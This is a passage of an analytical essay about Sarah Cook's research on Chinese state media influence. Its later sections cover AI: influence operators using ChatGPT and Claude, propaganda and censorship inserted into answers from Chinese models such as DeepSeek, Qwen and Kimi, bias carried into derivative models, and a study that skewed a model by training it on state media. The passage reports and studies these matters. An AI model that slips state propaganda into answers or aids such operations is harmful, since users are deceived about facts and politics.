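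By September 2018, Cook's work had widened from newspapers and television to the networks and apps that carry the news. That month she described to a House subcommittee how China planned to become a "cyber superpower", what this meant for internet freedom and how the United States could respond.

Cook returned to the commission in March 2023 and based her testimony on the 2022 report, which calls for more local expertise on China, support for investigative journalism, disclosure of who owns media companies, and stronger legal protection for the press. It also warns governments against restricting access to information in the name of fighting Chinese influence. Later that year, Cook told the Senate Intelligence Committee about the party's aims in the US media and how well the country was resisting them.

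Cook consistently favoured disclosure over bans, in keeping with her view that open societies resist influence best when they protect a free press. In 2017 she warned policymakers not to arbitrarily limit Americans' access to information, and in 2022 she criticised India's bans on Chinese apps and the United States' attempt to impose similar ones. But disclosure only works if it is enforced, and in 16 of the 30 countries, the researchers found Chinese government-linked accounts without the labels that social media companies had promised.

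### Whether influence efforts change opinion

Researchers can document what the party does much more easily than they can show what effect it has. They can count newspaper supplements, television agreements and fake accounts, but to measure persuasion they would need to know what people would have thought without these efforts.

Cook's assessment of how well Beijing's foreign media efforts worked changed over time. In 2017 she called the results in the United States "mixed". In 2020 she thought the efforts had been fairly effective at improving or maintaining China's image in developing countries. By 2022 she wrote of growing investment and "limited returns".

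Cook's best evidence in *Beijing's Global Megaphone* that Chinese media changes people's opinions was a 2016 study by Catie Snow Bailard. Bailard compared China's growing media presence in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda with public opinion of China between 2006 and 2013. In many cases, opinion had improved more where Chinese media had a larger presence and people had better access to the relevant technology. This correlation does not establish that the media caused the improvement, because Chinese trade and construction could have grown in the same places and improved China's reputation on their own.

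Other scholars found little evidence that Chinese media had persuaded audiences. Herman Wasserman and Dani Madrid-Morales studied university students in Kenya and South Africa and reported in 2018 that few used Chinese media and many distrusted it. In surveys, South African journalists expressed similar distrust because of state control. Cook also cites this work, and her own observations in the United States are consistent with it. In 2017 most of CGTN America's YouTube videos had no more than a few hundred views. One of its most popular videos, about the happy life of a panda nanny, had almost 900,000.

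By December 2019, CGTN's English Facebook page had 90 million followers, more than any other media outlet, and Facebook said it had found very few fake followers on Chinese state media pages. But the network had recruited followers with advertisements, many of them showing pandas or the Great Wall, so following the page is very weak evidence of a person's view of the Chinese government.

Much of this evidence concerns media that people know to be Chinese, but Cook's main argument is about content whose origin they may not recognise. Chinese officials place their material in local newspapers and broadcasts, which have larger audiences and are more trusted, a practice they call "borrowing the boat to reach the sea". Freedom House found such content in more than 130 outlets, often without a clear label. A student who distrusts CGTN might still believe the same story in a familiar newspaper,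 so the studies of students and journalists do not show whether such content persuades people.

Cook's findings also suggest that placing Chinese state content in foreign outlets has its limits as a way to gain influence. In 27 of the 30 countries studied, outlets that carried this content also published more critical or unfavourable news about Beijing, so readers in most places could compare the official version with other reporting. News organisations in at least 10 countries ended their partnerships with Chinese state media.

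Public opinion also became less favourable to China or its government in 23 of the 30 countries. Cook blamed this largely on Beijing's behaviour, including its crackdown in Hong Kong, its treatment of minorities in Xinjiang and its attempt to cover up the first COVID-19 outbreak. The decline is therefore weak evidence that propaganda failed, because opinion might have fallen even further without it, but it does show that China's media spending could not outweigh very bad news.

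The evidence that Beijing can keep information out of the news is stronger. Journalists in 18 countries reported avoiding or softening stories, and some of the clearest examples come from Chinese-language media. In one Australian study that Cook cites, researchers looked at what Chinese-language news providers published on the messaging app WeChat between March and August 2017. They found no articles about Chinese politics, although a major party congress was approaching. The study cannot show whether WeChat censored the news or editors censored themselves.

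Andrew Chubb, who also gave evidence for the commission's March 2023 hearing, reached a related conclusion in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023). He argued that Beijing's most demonstrable impact overseas had been on civil liberties and human rights, although election interference and the co-opting of elites were also significant risks. His view gives more weight to Beijing's silencing of journalists and exiles than to its success in persuading readers.

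Silencing critics may also matter more to the party than making China popular abroad. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's External Propaganda Activities* (2026), China's leaders believe that a hostile West is spreading "subversive" ideas within China and among Chinese people abroad. If so, opinion polls of the general public measure only part of what the party wants to achieve. For example, the party could keep political news from Chinese Australians without making China more popular in Australia.

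Even among Chinese speakers, control over distribution does not guarantee an audience. In 2016, state broadcaster CCTV's news channel was available in 90.7 million American cable households and NTDTV in 5.9 million. Yet in 2017, NTDTV's Chinese-language website ranked well above CCTV's in the United States. Cook used the cable figures as evidence of Beijing's dominance and the website rankings as evidence of its limits, but neither measures what Chinese Americans watched or believed.

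## Independent writing since 2023, from disinformation to Chinese AI models

Since leaving Freedom House, Cook has worked without the large teams behind her earlier reports. In much of her writing, she now interprets investigations by technology companies, intelligence agencies and other researchers. She publishes this work in her newsletter, *UnderReported China*, and sometimes also in *The Diplomat* or through a think tank.

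### *UnderReported China*

Each issue combines Cook's analysis with notes on other people's research and a reminder of prisoners in China. In her launch post, Cook said she hoped to help policymakers, technology firms, civil society and ordinary voters deal with Chinese interference.

The September 2025 issue followed this pattern. After a long article on AI and disinformation, Cook summarised research on two malware campaigns that used fake websites for the Dalai Lama's 90th birthday to spy on Tibetans. In the section on prisoners, she discussed a new report on Hong Kong, where more than 1,900 political prisoners made up nearly a quarter of the prison population. She compared a compulsory indoctrination programme in Hong Kong's prisons with the "transformation" of Falun Gong practitioners, Uyghurs and Tibetans. The comparison extended her older argument that the authorities reuse their methods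 on new groups.

The newsletter is small. Reletter's June 2026 directory page, *UnderReported China*, lists 23 issues, about one a month, and quotes a note from that spring in which Cook thanked more than 1,500 subscribers. In the latest issue listed, from May 2026, she suggested three subjects for President Trump to raise with Xi in Beijing, including transnational repression (a government's intimidation or punishment of critics who live abroad).

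### Forecasting interference in the 2024 US elections

Cook began the newsletter with a series on how China might interfere in the November 2024 elections, and gave a version of her forecast in The Diplomat's *China's Disinformation and US Elections* (2024). She thought Beijing was unlikely to back a presidential candidate because the two parties had similar policies on China. She called some attempt to influence American voters "almost certain", and said it was "not out of the question" that a campaign would smear members of Congress who criticised Beijing.

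She based this on cases in other countries. In Canada, for example, China-linked operations had targeted four members of parliament with false stories on WeChat and had pressed community groups not to invite them to events. Cook noticed that the campaigns she reviewed had targeted individual critics of Beijing, some of whom it had already sanctioned, and that only those in Taiwan had favoured a party. Among Americans who fitted that description, she named Jim McGovern, Ted Cruz, Chris Smith and Sherrod Brown. She thought Brown could be especially vulnerable because his Senate race in Ohio was close.

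The forecast was broadly right. On 23 October, Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) described campaigns by a network of fake accounts linked to China's Ministry of Public Security. The network attacked Representatives Barry Moore and Michael McCaul and Senators Marco Rubio and Marsha Blackburn, all of whom had publicly denounced the Chinese government. McCaul fitted Cook's criteria especially well because Beijing had sanctioned him in 2023 after he visited Taiwan. US intelligence agencies also concluded that China was targeting congressional candidates it saw as a threat, whatever their party, but was not trying to influence the presidential race. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, reported their conclusion in *30 Days Until Election 2024* (2024).

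But Cook was not far ahead of the official view. A month before her first issue, ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) had already said that China probably did not plan to influence the presidential result but might try to denigrate candidates in other races. Microsoft dated the start of the campaigns to July, so some of what she described as possible was already happening. Cook had named four politicians, two from each party. None of them appears among Microsoft's four examples, who were all Republicans.

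The campaigns also seem to have achieved little. The posts about Moore drew some reactions from real users, but the campaign against Blackburn, which also promoted her Democratic opponent, drew almost none. Rubio was not up for election that year, so his case looks more like harassment of a critic than an attempt to win a race. Cook had long argued that silencing critics was one of the party's main aims abroad.

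### AI in influence operations

By September 2025, Cook had turned to how these operations use generative AI. *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, The Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived*, which The Diplomat also published, brought together recent findings by OpenAI, Meta, two Vanderbilt University professors, and Graphika, a company that investigates social media networks.

Much of the AI use she described was for producing content. Graphika had found 11 fake news websites that published AI-written summaries of articles from the state broadcaster CGTN in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT users who generated comments both for and against US tariffs that purported to be from Americans. Other users had written comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the CCP, then used ChatGPT to write an article claiming that the game had faced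 a widespread backlash.

Cook was more struck by the use of AI to run the operations. According to her summary, users asked ChatGPT when to post for the most attention and requested code to collect profiles and follower lists from the social networks X and Bluesky. Some had it draft a performance review of their operation, and the steps in the review matched what OpenAI had observed. The Vanderbilt professors had studied documents linked to GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had compiled profiles of 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 political figures.

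A later case fits this part of her argument. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that misused its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

Many of the operations covered subjects that had little to do with China, such as food insecurity in the United States and the closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Meta had removed 157 Facebook and 17 Instagram accounts whose operators posed as local people in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. Graphika also found that the code of the fake news sites contained instructions to write for children aged 8 to 16.

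Cook acknowledged that the investigators had avoided firm claims about who was responsible, but thought the combined evidence pointed to China's propaganda and security authorities. The evidence is strongest for Graphika's network. The operators had registered all 11 sites through Alibaba Cloud in China, one registrant had links to a state-owned company connected to CGTN, and the network's social media accounts followed CGTN's posting schedule almost to the minute. The evidence on the ChatGPT users is much weaker. One of them claimed to work for the party's propaganda department, but OpenAI could not verify this. Since these were separate operations, good evidence about one does little to identify who ran another.

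Few of the operations reached many people. OpenAI rated their impact at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. The Facebook pages that Graphika found had 3,000 to 6,000 followers each but hardly any likes. An account on Bluesky that posed as a group of US veterans did better, with more than 11,000 followers.

These figures may understate the problem, because OpenAI caught some operations early and investigators cannot rate the ones they miss. Cook pointed out that nobody knew whether Chinese operators were using other AI tools, such as X's Grok, in similar ways. The investigations provide good evidence that operators have adopted AI, but little that it has won them a larger audience.

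### Where people use DeepSeek

Beijing may be able to reach users of Chinese chatbots without fake accounts. In early 2026, Cook examined in *China's DeepSeek* how far the Chinese AI model, which had become famous a year earlier, had spread around the world. She had heard on a podcast that it was the default chatbot on phones from the Chinese company Huawei, including those sold abroad.

Her main evidence was a map in Microsoft's report *Global AI Adoption in 2025* that shades countries by DeepSeek's estimated market share. Microsoft labelled only some countries, so Cook worked out the market-share bands for the rest from the shading and added Freedom House's ratings.

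| DeepSeek's market share | Examples | Freedom House rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21% or more | China (89%), Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%), Russia (43%), Iran (25%), Syria (23%) | Not Free |
| 16–20% | Ethiopia (18%), Zimbabwe (17%), Yemen, Iraq | Not Free |
| 11–15% | South Africa | Free |
| 11–15% | Kenya, Zambia, Malawi, Mozambique | Partly Free |
| 11–15% | Uganda, Tanzania, Venezuela, Laos | Not Free |
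| 6–10% | Ghana, Botswana, Spain, Canada | Free |
| 6–10% | Nigeria, Indonesia, Colombia, Peru | Partly Free |
| 6–10% | Vietnam, Algeria, Rwanda | Not Free |

Cook counted 57 countries where DeepSeek had at least 6 percent of the market, 26 of which Freedom House rated Free or Partly Free. She worried that a default version of DeepSeek on cheap phones could sway public opinion in democracies with upcoming elections, such as Kenya and Peru.

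The map supports the first part of this argument, that DeepSeek has users in many democracies. But it shows DeepSeek's share of AI users, so even 15 percent may be a small group where few people use AI. The map also doesn't show what users ask about, so a student in Nairobi who uses DeepSeek for mathematics homework counts the same as one who asks it about Taiwan.

To show that using DeepSeek leads to political influence, Cook would also need evidence that people ask it about politics, get slanted answers in their own language, and believe them. She wrote only that DeepSeek "could" have these effects. There is some evidence on whether people believe what chatbots tell them. A study of nearly 77,000 people by the UK's AI Security Institute found that chatbots could be very effective at changing political opinions, though its researchers had instructed the chatbots to persuade. A chatbot that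 slips an official Chinese phrase into an answer may have a much weaker effect.

The role of phones is also uncertain. Cook introduced the Huawei claim with "If true", then found an Associated Press report that DeepSeek's popularity in many places correlated with its being the default on Chinese phones. She also found that Xiaomi and Oppo, which sell far more phones worldwide than Huawei, seemed to prefer Google's Gemini for their international models.

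### Propaganda in the answers of Chinese models

Cook took up the answers themselves in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, which CEPA published on 27 February 2026. A longer version followed in her newsletter. Cook, in *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, gave much of the credit to the researchers whose tests she was interpreting. She drew mainly on three European studies:

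- Estonia's intelligence service tested DeepSeek on subjects related to Estonian security, in Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*.
- Policy Genome, a non-profit, tested six models from different countries on Russia's war in Ukraine. Its founder described the results in Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*.
- The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, tested Chinese models and models built from them. Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, published the results with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency.

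| Study | Models | Size of the test | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | DeepSeek, version not given | Number of questions not given | Includes English and Chinese |
| Samokhodskyi | Six, including DeepSeek | Seven questions per language | English, Ukrainian and Russian |
| Colville and colleagues | Models from ten companies | Qualitative, with three attempts where an answer was in doubt | Includes English, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Hindi |

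Her first point was that the models often include official Chinese propaganda in their answers, sometimes when the question isn't about China. When the Estonians asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80 percent of DeepSeek's answer consisted of Chinese government talking points. Its reply about the killings of civilians in Bucha included the statement that China had "consistently supported peace and dialogue".

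Propaganda can also take the form of a recommendation. Colville and colleagues asked the online version of Kimi, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Its top suggestion was always a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by two universities, one of which had worked with the Xinjiang authorities on international publicity, though it also offered an international programme each time. Cook described this as steering users towards officially approved sources. Her description is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one question about one subject.

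These examples also support her second point, that content controls affect far more than the subjects Beijing censors at home. By content controls she meant the restrictions and preferred messages that Chinese authorities require or encourage. She extended the point to computer code. Researchers at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had found that DeepSeek was more likely to write code with serious security flaws when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet.

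Cook argued that all this reflected "deliberate" Chinese policy. Companies need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before offering a model to the public. They have to submit a test of 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90 percent of them. This gives companies a strong reason to train models to react to political subjects in general.

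The policy explains some results less well than others. DeepSeek answered all of Policy Genome's questions accurately in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29 percent), such as "special military operation" for the invasion. Samokhodskyi suggested that Russian state media in the training data could pull a model towards propaganda in Russian, which would require no instruction from Beijing. He wrote in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that his method was not meant to prove intent or causes.

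Cook also cited a list of five rules from Qwen3, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as evidence of its internal instructions. The rules included keeping answers about China positive and avoiding criticism. But researchers at the China Media Project had written the start of the model's reasoning, and their wording assumed it had rules about China to follow, so part of the list may be fabricated to fit. The comparison with other countries is better evidence, since the same approach produced a rule to be "neutral and objective" about the United States.

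A larger test, inspired by the Estonian findings, later supported Cook's argument. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes how a researcher at a Slovak institute asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. Excluding Taiwan, Chinese material replaced much or all of the answer in 551 of 5,760 English responses, just under 10 percent. On sensitive subjects such as human rights and political opposition, this happened in about a third of Kimi's responses and about a quarter of DeepSeek's. It did not happen on questions about food or geography, except those about Taiwan.

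The test is limited because Claude scored the answers, each model got each question only once per language, and the service that delivered the answers could switch between versions of a model. The result is still much harder to dismiss than a few striking examples about Ukraine or Estonia.

### Derivative models and differences between languages

Cook's third point was that content controls carry over into derivative models, which developers make by retraining or adapting an existing one. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are open-weight models (Cook uses the more common term "open-source"), so anyone can download their trained parameters and build on them. She thought this mattered particularly in the United States and Europe, where few people use Chinese chatbots directly but developers like the models because they are cheap and capable.

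To illustrate the scale, she wrote that Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than 9.5 million times in October and November 2025 and had served as the base for about 2,800 others. Colville and colleagues gave those figures for a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so her account understates Qwen's popularity. That model was also milder than the newer Qwen3. On first impression it seemed almost free of information control, and it could discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, though it followed the party's line on some subjects, such as human rights in Tibet. The number of derivative models is therefore a poor measure of how much censorship they inherit.

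The individual cases are more convincing. The Japanese company Abeja had used government grants to build a model on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked the model in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, it once replied that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced answer to a question in English about Taiwan's history. When the researchers added a stray apostrophe to the question, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

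Cook quoted the researchers' conclusion that none of the ten companies' models was "completely free of Chinese information guidance". A single slanted answer is enough to fail that standard. NurAI's first answer about Taiwan suggests that retraining can work in part, and the researchers blamed its failures mainly on cost. Developers can also add their own censorship, as when models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

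Finally, Cook noted that answers vary with language, version and date, which makes it hard to say how widespread the distortions are. Researchers had found traces of Chinese controls in eight languages "collectively spoken by billions", including Thai and Hindi. But when they asked Qwen3 about Xinjiang, its answers in English aggressively defended the Chinese government, while those in Thai and Hindi cited criticism from human rights groups, so finding a trace in a language does not mean that its speakers usually get propaganda.

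CEIAS found a clearer pattern for Mandarin. On the ten most sensitive subjects, the share of answers with substantial Chinese insertions rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. Kimi's share doubled to 83 percent, while the newer Qwen 3.5's stayed at about 14 percent. Some of Cook's claims about "Chinese models" are therefore too broad.

### Western models and Cook's recommendations

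Cook's article left out related problems with American models. In the Policy Genome test she cited, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok never endorsed Russian propaganda outright, but in 5 to 19 percent of cases they presented established facts about the war as a matter of perspective.

After she wrote, a study in *Nature* provided stronger evidence. It found that Chinese state media had entered the data used to train AI models, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. The researchers gave an older Meta model extra training on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. It then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. The researchers also asked two OpenAI and two Anthropic models the same questions in Chinese and English. Depending on the model, the Chinese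 answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69 to 88 percent of the time.

The two groups of models still differ. American companies do not need Beijing's approval, and the study did not show that China had deliberately manipulated their models. In a separate study that CEIAS summarised, Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of 145 politically sensitive questions, while Western models refused at most 3 percent. But an American model may still reflect Chinese state influence, especially when people use it in Chinese.

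That affects the first of Cook's three recommendations. She wanted governments and funders to warn software developers about the problem, promote open-source models from outside China, and support thorough retraining of the Chinese ones. Switching to another country's model would avoid the Chinese approval system but not the state media in the training data.

Her second recommendation deals with this better. She called for rules that make developers disclose which model they built on, and for publicly funded, independent audits of important AI systems, whatever their origin. As in her earlier advice on foreign media, she preferred disclosure to bans. Her third recommendation was to teach people, in schools and public media-literacy programmes, how Beijing's controls shape the answers of Chinese models.

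Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially retrains a model takes on heavier legal duties than one that only uses it. Colville and colleagues warned that this encourages companies to retrain Chinese models as little as possible. They suggested that the EU use its public computing resources to retrain the models and share the results, an idea close to one Cook endorsed.

Cook thought the audits should ideally be annual, which may be too slow to keep up with new models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and by April 2026 the CEIAS researcher was testing Kimi K2.5.
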